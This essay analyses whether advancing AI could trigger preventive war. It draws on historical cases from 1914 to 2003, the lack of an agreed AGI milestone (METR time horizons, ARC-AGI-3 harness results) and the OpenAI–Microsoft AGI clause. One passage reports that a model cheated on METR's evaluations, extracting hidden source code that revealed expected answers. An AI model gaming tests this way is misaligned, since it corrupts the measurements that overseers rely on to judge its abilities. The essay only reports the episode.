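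Levy, though, writes in *Preventive War* that he can think of no case in which the wish to forestall a rival's rise was enough by itself to cause a war. Scholars disagree about how much that wish contributed in 1914, 1941, 1956 and 2003. The evidence is better on how leaders in each case chose when to go to war.

### Germany in 1914

In 1914, Russia was enlarging its army and building railways that would bring its troops to the German border faster. German leaders expected Russia to finish this work by about 1917. According to Levy, their generals were confident that they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they might lose a war against Russia and France together.

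In *New Light on 1914?* (2017), Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues debate how far this fear explains the First World War. Marc Trachtenberg thinks it clearly shaped German policy. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, said in 1914 that Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies, but that in two or three years he would not know how to deal with them. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg admitted in 1918 that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war". Other historians disagree. Thomas Otte argues that Bethmann gave no thought to preventive war and was trying to confine the fighting to Austria and Serbia.

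Dale Copeland goes further than Trachtenberg and argues that Germany preferred a general war to any settlement. He relies partly on the diary of Bethmann's secretary, Kurt Riezler, who recorded the chancellor saying in early July that the future belonged to Russia. Some historians suspect that Riezler revised these entries later. Stephen Schuker also blames Germany but rejects the word "preventive", because German leaders had no intelligence that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed. This amounts to saying that the fear was unfounded, but a war can be preventive in motive even if the attacker has misjudged its rival.

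Germany's fear of Russia, however much it mattered, was tied to a particular year. Levy treats 1917 as the date of an expected jump in Russian strength, which makes it something like a threshold three years after 1914. Germany's own preparations also affected the timing. At a meeting with the Kaiser in December 1912, Moltke wanted war "the sooner the better", but Admiral Tirpitz asked for eighteen months to widen the Kiel Canal for the newest battleships. Copeland believes Germany restrained Austria during the Balkan crisis of 1912–13 because it was not ready for war, and encouraged Austria in 1914 because by then it was ready.

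A Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austrian throne, and Austria attacked Serbia. Neither event was connected to the Russian army programme. On Copeland's account, Bethmann and Moltke then held back German mobilisation until Russia had ordered its own, so that Germans would believe Russia had started the war. They needed an event that would justify war to the public, as the argument about thresholds assumes, but they got one by letting the crisis over Serbia continue.

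### Japan in 1941

Japan bought most of its oil from the United States. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets and oil shipments stopped. Admiral Nagano, chief of the naval staff, told the emperor that the country's reserves would last about two years, or eighteen months if it went to war. The United States was also building a much larger fleet, so Japan's navy would soon be far weaker by comparison. In September Japan's leaders agreed to decide on war if diplomacy offered no prospect of success by early October. They later extended the deadline to the end of November and attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

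Copeland regards Japan's 1941 attack on the United States as a desperate preventive war. He argues that Japanese leaders expected economic and military decline because trade restrictions dating from the Depression would cut them off from the resources they needed. The main objection is that Japan was fighting for an empire. It had been at war in China since 1937, it wanted the oil of the Dutch East Indies, and it could probably have got the American sanctions lifted by giving up its conquests. The two readings are partly compatible, because the decline Japan feared resulted largely from the expansion it refused to abandon.

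Levy notes that weaker states rarely start preventive wars against stronger ones, and he calls Japan an important exception. He connects this exception with psychological evidence that people take greater risks to avoid losses than to make gains. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes large, rapid economic shifts as exceedingly rare. In Japan's case, sanctions produced such a shift within months, much faster than economic growth would have.

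The oil cut-off was sudden and visible, but it was not a step in an American weapons programme. Japan's leaders were tracking the decline of their own reserves, which they could measure far better than American plans. Similarly, a government that lost access to advanced AI chips could estimate how quickly its own computers were falling behind without knowing what its rival's AI could do.

### Israel in 1956

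In 1955 Egypt agreed to buy an unprecedented quantity of weapons from communist Czechoslovakia. Levy counts the expected jump in Egypt's military strength among those that gave states a motive for preventive war. Israeli leaders already believed that a second war with Egypt was inevitable, and at first they could not get comparable weapons from France or the United States.

If the arms deal was a threshold, it delayed war at first. *The Sinai War and Suez Crisis, 1956-7* (Golani, 2010) describes how Israel had been preparing to open the Straits of Tiran by force, because Egypt had closed them to Israeli ships. When news of the deal came, David Ben-Gurion told his government and army to do nothing that might lead to war until Israel had an arms deal of its own. Moshe Dayan, the army's chief of staff, wanted to fight Egypt soon, because he thought Israel was losing the deterrence it had won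 in 1948–49.

Israel signed a secret arms agreement with France in June 1956 and received its first shipment of weapons on 24 July. Two days later, Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company. Britain and France wanted a pretext to invade Egypt, and in October Israel agreed with them to provide one by attacking first. Israel invaded Sinai on 29 October. By then, Egypt had received only a small part of the Czech weapons and had not yet put them into operation.

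Scholars who doubt that the 1956 war was mainly preventive offer two other explanations. Israel's leaders said that they were responding to years of cross-border attacks, and *Israel's way to the 1956 war* notes that many historians have accepted some version of this. *The domestic sources of Israel's decision to launch the 1956 Sinai campaign* (2015) argues that domestic politics mattered just as much. Mass immigration had caused a severe economic crisis, and Ben-Gurion, his party's bosses and the army each saw war as a way to advance their own aims.

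The arms deal helps explain why Israel preferred to fight in 1956 rather than several years later. The particular week of the attack depended on the British and French plan and on the Suez Canal dispute, which Israel had at first been glad to stay out of.

### The United States and Iraq in 2003

In *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Kocher calls the 2003 invasion of Iraq a preventive war to stop Saddam Hussein from acquiring nuclear weapons. Levy says more cautiously that American leaders used popular fears of an Iraqi bomb as a main justification. Other scholars think the Bush administration mainly wanted to demonstrate American power after the attacks of 11 September 2001, or to replace a hostile dictatorship with a democracy. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, said afterwards that officials had settled on weapons of mass destruction as the reason for war because it was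 the one reason everyone could agree on.

Iraq had not crossed any nuclear threshold when the United States invaded in 2003. An American intelligence estimate of October 2002 judged that Iraq probably could not make a bomb before 2007 to 2009 unless it obtained fissile material abroad. Shortly before the war, IAEA inspectors told the Security Council that they had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The American-led team that searched the country after the invasion concluded that Iraq had in fact ended the programme in 1991.

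President George W. Bush treated the lack of proof as a reason to attack Iraq. He said in October 2002 that the United States could not wait for a smoking gun that might take the form of a mushroom cloud. He used Iraq's obligations to the inspectors as a deadline, and then gave Saddam Hussein an ultimatum to leave Iraq within 48 hours.

Wolfowitz's remark gives some support to the idea that a government needs a focal point, since American officials needed a reason they could share. But the reason they chose was a prediction about Iraq, and they acted on it while inspectors were still looking for evidence.

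### What the statistics show

These four cases are all wars, so they cannot show how often fear of a rising rival leads to war. Such fear often does not lead to war. Levy points out that Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century without fighting. According to 1914-1918-online, German generals called for preventive war in 1875, 1887 and 1905, and political leaders refused each time.

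Statistical studies can include pairs of states that stayed at peace, but they have to measure what leaders expected, and published data mostly record the power states already had. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Bell and Johnson 2015) uses a statistical model to forecast states' future power and, from that, each state's future chance of winning a war against each potential opponent. When a state's chance rose, the opponent became more likely to start a war against it. This supports the general theory that states fight to forestall a rival's rise.

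However, the forecasts come from a model, and leaders at the time may have expected something different. Levy also warns that the standard indicators, such as the size of armies, economies and populations, miss sudden changes in power from a completed railway or a new technology. A result about expected power in general therefore doesn't show whether states are more likely to fight when a shift has a visible threshold than when it has none.

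In the mathematical model in *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022), an unlikely but extreme shift in power is more dangerous than a more likely but milder one. That is worrying for AI, because many governments might consider a decisive AI advantage unlikely but overwhelming if it came. The claim about extreme shifts rests on the model, since the study's historical evidence, on pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992, concerns a separate finding that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely.

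### Too late or too early

Some people conclude from the lack of a threshold that no single advance in AI will ever seem worth a war, so a government will keep postponing its decision until it is too late. Others conclude that a frightened government will act early because it will not expect a clearer warning later.

The same facts could lead a government to fight at once or never to fight. Suppose a rival's AI will improve in twenty equal steps, and with each step the government will lose 2 per cent of everything at stake between the two. It would lose 15 per cent by going to war, which would prevent later steps but not undo earlier ones. If the government considers each step separately, it never fights, because 2 is less than 15, and it ends up losing 40 per cent. Adding up all the steps in advance would give it a reason to fight at once.

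In this example, war is still worthwhile after twelve steps, when the government has 16 per cent left to lose. After the thirteenth, it has only 14 per cent left to lose and is better off accepting its losses. The thirteenth step need not look any different from the twelfth. If the damage from a war would exceed 40 per cent, as it almost certainly would between nuclear powers, neither government has a reason to fight at any stage.

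Postponement seems the more likely mistake for elected leaders. Levy notes that they would suffer the political damage from a war now, whereas they can leave the consequences of delay to their successors. It is also the more likely mistake for a government that reacts to events, because each event is minor when AI progresses slowly.

Early action is more likely when officials trust a forecast. German leaders in 1914 had a forecast that their generals broadly shared, partly because armies and railways take a fairly predictable time to build. Forecasts of AGI vary much more. In the collection from Perry World House and RAND, the political scientist Sarah Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Miles Brundage, a specialist in AI policy, expects that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost all economically valuable work done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. Officials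 who believed Brundage would feel much more pressure to act than those who believed Kreps, and a government with both kinds of official might not agree on a date.

A crisis over something else could end that disagreement. If the United States and China were already close to fighting over Taiwan, officials who feared the other side's AI could argue that this was the best time for a war they expected anyway. They would not need to prove that an AI programme had reached a particular stage, just as Germany did not have to prove anything about Russian railways. The lack of an AI threshold would then affect which crisis became a war more than whether a war could happen.

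### The ambiguous period before AGI

Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure about each other's capabilities, intentions and red lines. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The comparison is imperfect because none of those crises became a preventive war between the two countries, and Kennedy's clearly stated red line contributed to the crisis in Cuba.

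She proposes shortening this period and making it easier to observe. She thinks countries should develop AGI quickly while letting key governments and companies follow progress through published test results, the scale of training and the energy use of computing sites. She expects AGI, once it exists, to reduce misunderstandings further by helping governments predict how a rival would interpret their actions. Rivals could run their own simulations using shared methods, without handing over their models.

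Speed and openness would not necessarily come together. Brundage argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. He notes that outside testing of new models now lasts days or weeks, whereas companies sometimes used to hold models back for months. Kreps acknowledges that a government that reveals its progress could lose out to one that hides it, but she hopes that rivals will still disclose a little at a time because both want to avoid a catastrophic mistake.

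Faster progress could also strengthen the motive for war. Levy points out that a rapid shift leaves the declining state less time to build up its strength, find allies or reach an accommodation. If AI development sped up in secret, the uncertain period would be shorter, but governments would have less time to find out what their rivals were doing before deciding whether to go to war.

Openness is therefore the more valuable half of Kreps's proposal, but it also carries a risk. Reliable information would reassure a government if its rival was far from AGI, but could give it the warning it had lacked if the rival was close.

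## Why has AI progress produced no agreed milestone?

Two governments could share everything Kreps wants them to, including test results and the scale of training, and still disagree about whether anyone had built AGI. In February 2026 four academics argued in *Nature* that AI already had human-level intelligence. Seven months later a stronger system beat people at a prominent AI test, but the test's organisers said they still lacked the evidence to call it AGI.

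### Definitions that disagree

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anyone applying this definition has to decide how much work counts as "most", and whether a system must be doing the work or only be able to do it. If it must be doing the work, the proof would come from employment and output figures, long after engineers had built the system.

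In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed a scale instead of a single milestone. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) describes its six levels, from no AI at Level 0 to AI that outperforms everyone at Level 5. A Level 4 system performs at least as well as the top 1 per cent of skilled adults. The scale rates narrow and general systems separately. The chess computer Deep Blue is at Level 4 among narrow systems, but no general system had reached that level. A government using this scale would still have to choose which level to fear, and years might separate one level from the next.

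Google researchers returned to the problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). They call the levels a first step, and say the field's lack of empirical grounding makes it hard for policymakers to govern AI well. To remedy this, they propose a list of the mental abilities an AGI should match.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most precise definition, which compares AI with a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, weights them equally, and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. A score of 100 per cent means AGI. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent.

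GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but nothing for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. A system with full marks on everything except memory, where it scored nothing, would reach 90 per cent. It would not be AGI on this definition, though a rival might already have good reason to fear it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are measuring "human-level" AI, not "economy-level" AI, and that their score does not directly predict automation. A system could therefore pass their test and fail OpenAI's. Two of these researchers, Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, also helped to write the proposal for MAIM, the deterrence scheme whose critics complain of unclear red lines. Their definition of AGI sets a line at 100 per cent, but people have to assess the tasks by hand.

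Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that "by reasonable standards" artificial systems are already generally intelligent, a conclusion quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* They start from Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in written conversation, and argue that current AI would have satisfied him. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply on a philosophy blog, objects that they shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters for war because a system can be intelligent across many subjects without giving its owner any decisive advantage.

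In *AI and the human mind*, a reply also published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that it is a mistake to compare people and language models by their outputs alone. Nobody fully understands how human minds produce intelligent behaviour, but people built language models to predict text, and he thinks this mechanism explains what the models do without crediting them with intelligence. He would accept that a system is AGI only if its known mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour.

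No test score could meet that standard, because every score is an output of the mechanism. The standard is also of little use to a general, because an AI system that designs a better missile is equally dangerous whether or not engineers can explain how it did so.

### Progress as a slope

A government could ignore the word "AGI" and track capability directly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, or a little over a point a month. Any threshold on that scale would be a limit of degree, the kind that Schelling thought was hard to maintain.

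METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes a measure that is easier to picture. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR fits a smooth curve to the results, which can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

P is the model's chance of success at a task that takes a person time t, h is its time horizon, and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50 per cent when t equals h, but it falls smoothly through that point. If the horizon is 16 hours and b is set at 1 for illustration, the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time at four-hour tasks, but reaches 99 per cent only at tasks of about ten minutes. The same model might therefore count as a 16-hour system for an office that can check its work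 and a ten-minute system for an air force that needs near-certainty.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original results showed time horizons doubling every four months, an eightfold increase in a year. Such growth can transform an economy, but a curve that keeps doubling has no natural turning point and looks about to take off from any position along it.

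The measurements also became less reliable as the models improved. In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at 16 hours or more. It warned that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A government that had set its threshold at a working week could not have reliably determined from these measurements whether a model had reached it.

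A month later METR (2026) reported a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of its time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the cheating.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America, citing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at judgement than at coding. METR's staff asked models to design new AI tests and found none of the tests useful. This is the unevenness Mazarr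 expects of superintelligence, and it makes a single date for "reaching" AGI harder to defend.

### Astra and the puzzle games

Passing a test that is easy for people and very hard for machines might be a clearer milestone. ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, was a good candidate. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, then win in as few moves as possible. People can solve all of the games. The foundation set its human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles.

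OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and ARC Prize published its results for the model the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of scores because ARC Prize ran the model in two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model can remember from one step to the next. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between steps and condense long histories.

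| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored far higher in OpenAI's harness with reasoning turned off than in the neutral harness at maximum effort. A government with a red line at 90 per cent would have seen the same model score both above and below it on the same day.

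OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the higher figure and claimed that the model "saturates" the test, meaning that it leaves almost nothing more to gain. The announcement's table set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW repeated this comparison in its launch coverage, but its later article, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, points out that it was misleading because Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. The article also reports that with a harness built by the chip maker Nvidia, an older model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, went from scoring 30.2 per cent to clearing every level. If the harness counts, it is hard to say which model passed first.

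OpenAI's customers can use the features in the Provider Adapter harness, so 99.9 per cent is a fair picture of what a working system can do. The lower score is the better guide to how models from different companies compare. An intelligence agency would want to know both scores, and would have to explain the 37-point difference to a minister.

ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had said at the test's launch that saturating the test would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Astra met the efficiency half of that definition on the games, needing fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels in the Provider Adapter harness.

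ARC Prize is now considering what its next test should measure. It designs each test to expose what AI still cannot do, so when AI passes one, a harder one follows. This is a sensible way to direct research, but it means the designers themselves keep raising the threshold. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expected people to decide in retrospect when AGI was created, and thought they might choose this model.

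Two months later Astra did badly on a test closer to OpenAI's economic definition. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, gave AI agents long tasks in eleven fields, including finance, law and chip design. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report, gives Astra's success rate as 9.6 per cent and the best model's as 12 per cent. Every model scored zero in law. Safety filters that block some requests lowered Astra's score, and it came first when SemiAnalysis excluded the fields where the filters applied. Even so, a government could have concluded that AGI had arrived or that it was far away, depending on which of the two tests it picked.

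### From ability to power

Suppose that governments did agree on a test. Passing it would still not show when a rival could use the technology to gain power.

Companies use new models themselves before they sell them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026 and were still unreleased in early November, although staff were already using the most capable internal model. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected testers before its general release. In Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race*, the company says its Chrome team used Argon to finish months of work on the browser's code in weeks. A rival that waits for a product launch will therefore learn of a new ability some time after the company has it.

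Military and economic effects come later still, and benchmarks may exaggerate how close they are. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on METR's time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. A notable weakness is that he uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has published less about its internal use. But he plausibly attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, when much real work is messier.

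The AI capabilities that a nuclear-armed rival would fear most require hardware as well as software. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that AI could find a country's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design an impenetrable missile defence. Either would threaten the rival's ability to retaliate. They also cite Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such schemes and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. A navy would also have to build sensors and ships to hunt submarines, and a missile shield would need interceptors. Outsiders might see these being built, so the best warning of a decisive advantage could come from shipyards and launch sites rather than AI laboratories.

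A nuclear test shows that a state has a working device, though not that it can deliver one as a weapon. After Hiroshima, everyone knew what such a device could do to a city. If a laboratory demonstrated AGI, far more would remain uncertain. Nobody has seen a war in which one side had AGI, so other governments would have to guess what it meant for the balance of power.

### Would a sudden jump be unmistakable?

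All this evidence comes from a period of fast but fairly continuous progress, and future progress might be less continuous. ARC Prize called Astra a "noticeable step-function change", and the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent between two OpenAI models. If scores on one test can jump that much, perhaps scores on many tests could jump at once.

Astra showed no gain on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. It scored 61, the same as the model it replaced, according to TNW. But an intelligence explosion should affect nearly everything, and its speed alone might make it noticeable. If AI progressed at twice its earlier pace, a year's worth of improvement would take six months, and people could argue about whether the trend had changed. At ten times the earlier pace, it would take about five weeks, and the AI company's own researchers would almost certainly notice.

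METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on what insiders can see. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and staff. According to Infobae's summary in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI use, also with great uncertainty. It warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real gain.

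The early part of a possible intelligence explosion was ambiguous even to people with exceptional access. METR writes that much of the evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to read it. In informal polls, some staff estimated that the newest model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and one person's productivity is not the same as the whole company's. A foreign spy who saw only those polls would have sent home a far more alarming report than METR's.

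Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single step up with Mythos, but that the internal models made this argument untenable. He adds that, before investigating, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the finished report and concluded that Anthropic had already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. If she is right, Anthropic crossed a threshold it had set in advance, and the public learned of it from her reading of the report.

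A much faster acceleration would be easier to recognise. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next year, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. The counter-case is therefore strongest for people inside the leading company, once the process is well under way. A rival government would need access to what they know, and the company has reasons to withhold it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup could show others how to go faster.

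## Could a company's declaration of AGI become a trigger?

A company's employees know the most about how far its AI has progressed, and if they built AGI, they could announce it. For nearly seven years, such an announcement by OpenAI would have had legal consequences, because its contracts with Microsoft, its biggest outside investor, tied some of Microsoft's rights to the arrival of AGI.

### The AGI clause

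When its partnership with Microsoft began in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The term "pre-AGI" excluded AGI itself from what Microsoft was getting. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* explains that this exclusion was originally meant to keep a potentially world-changing technology from ending up with a single profit-driven company.

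OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* shows that the 36-page contract defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's Charter. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which had six members when VentureBeat reported on it, had the power to decide whether a system met this definition. VentureBeat quoted OpenAI's explanation that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover any system the board decided was AGI.

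In 2023 Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI, and the two companies added a financial test called "Sufficient AGI". The test required returns of about $100 billion for OpenAI's early investors, according to a report by The Information cited in The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. A later report put Microsoft's share at $92 billion. That matches a target in Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023, which came out in court, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

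According to the later account, which The Decoder also relays, this test required OpenAI's board only to determine, using a method that Microsoft approved, that the AI could earn $100 billion of profit. People often summarised the test as defining AGI by $100 billion of profit, which omits that the AI did not have to earn the money. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so a test of actual earnings would have put AGI years away. The board could have claimed sufficient earning power much sooner.

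By 2025 the two companies were fighting over the clause. OpenAI wanted to restructure its profit-making arm and needed Microsoft's consent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that AGI was near. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed this as "AGI hype" and argued that the real test would be the world economy growing by 10 per cent a year. Futurism cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft feared a premature declaration, and one compromise under discussion was to replace AGI with superintelligence, which would have raised the threshold.

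OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Microsoft took away its power to declare AGI alone. An independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement did not name the experts, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that it was unclear what definition they would use. The companies said in February 2026 that the contractual definition and the process had not changed, but they rewrote the agreement again two months later.

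### What a declaration would have changed

The table sets out the terms that the companies announced or that the press reported.

| Period | Who decided | What would have followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2023 | OpenAI's board | AGI would fall outside Microsoft's licences |
| 2023 to October 2025 | OpenAI's board, with Microsoft approving the method for the profit test | As before, and passing the profit test would end Microsoft's exclusive rights |
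| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | OpenAI's revenue payments, Microsoft's exclusivity and its access to research methods would end |
| Since April 2026 | No announced procedure | No announced consequence |

Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI's main gain from a verified declaration of AGI would probably have been that it no longer had to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue. That share was reportedly about 20 per cent, so OpenAI would have saved about $2 billion a year for every $10 billion of annual sales. Microsoft would also have lost access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it would otherwise have kept through 2030. It would still have had a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI.

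Under the April 2026 terms announced by Microsoft (2026), its licence to OpenAI's models and products becomes non-exclusive and still runs to 2032. OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider. Its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, takes that phrase to mean that the clause is dead, and The Decoder also reports that it is gone. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or research methods, so some reference to AGI could survive in the part of the contract that covers those methods. But a declaration of AGI would no longer affect any payment or licence the companies have described.

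No version of the clause measured military power. If OpenAI's board had declared AGI in 2024, a foreign government would have had to guess whether the board was applying the 2019 definition or the profit test, and neither contract was public. A company might pass the profit test by selling a fairly ordinary assistant to a billion people, and a system that could find hidden submarines might fail it because it had no commercial use.

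An intelligence analyst would probably see the difference between a legal determination and a capability. That distinction might be lost by the time the news reached a head of government, who would hear that the leading American AI company had formally declared that it had AGI. If American diplomats then truthfully explained that this was a matter of contract law, the explanation would sound like an excuse.

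### The promise to assist a rival

OpenAI made another commitment that depended on AGI, and outsiders would have more easily seen it carried out. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

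Keeping this promise would have ended OpenAI's business as an independent competitor, so a foreign government would have learned much more from seeing it kept than from a press release. If a leading laboratory gave up its own models and sent its engineers to help a rival, its leaders would plainly believe that the rival was close to AGI. This might also alarm other countries, because it would concentrate American talent and computers in one project.

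The trigger was vague enough for OpenAI to avoid. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected AI to match the intellectual abilities of Nobel prizewinners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic presents itself as focused on safety, so by its own forecast it arguably met both conditions. OpenAI kept competing with it. OpenAI's leaders may have doubted the forecast or that Anthropic was value-aligned, and the Charter left both judgements to them.

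In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that omit the promise. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) reads the document as giving AGI less emphasis overall. The old Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so it is unclear whether the company considers itself bound by the promise.

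### What company leaders have claimed

Altman has been announcing or predicting AGI for years, not always seriously. In September 2023 he wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had achieved AGI internally, then added that he was joking. He later said that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", and that someone would probably develop it during the current presidential term. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed OpenAI's restructuring, quotes both statements. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single person by about the end of 2025. That date passed without general agreement that this had happened.

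OpenAI made its strongest claim so far when it launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and welcomed people to "the AGI era". Altman had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast days earlier, according to the blog post *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026).

Press reports differed on what OpenAI had declared. Fried's Axios report, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), described OpenAI as claiming that Astra may represent AGI. Three days later, a summary by the aggregator Kagi News, *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026), described OpenAI as saying that Astra had crossed the threshold. A government whose red line was such a declaration would have had to decide whether "the AGI era" counted.

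Three days after the launch, OpenAI made a narrower claim in a post called *Research acceleration*. It said that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it had set in October 2025 with a deadline of September 2026. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security, a trade news site, reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

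The research-intern statement is more useful to a rival's analysts than the AGI slogan because it describes a particular ability that bears on whether AI is starting to improve itself. But OpenAI chose the goal, defined it and measured its own progress. Few people outside the field would know why an AI that can do a research intern's work should worry them.

The claims continued after Astra. In November Altman told an energy conference in Abu Dhabi that AI was now "mostly smarter" than the smartest scientists, which he said had mostly not been true at the start of the year. Daily Sabah's *AI models smarter than brightest scientists* also reports that OpenAI announced partnerships at the event with an Emirati technology group and the state oil company. In December he said at Amazon's cloud-computing conference that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe.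 Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Amazon expanded their partnership there. Altman may have believed both claims, but he made them to audiences that included customers.

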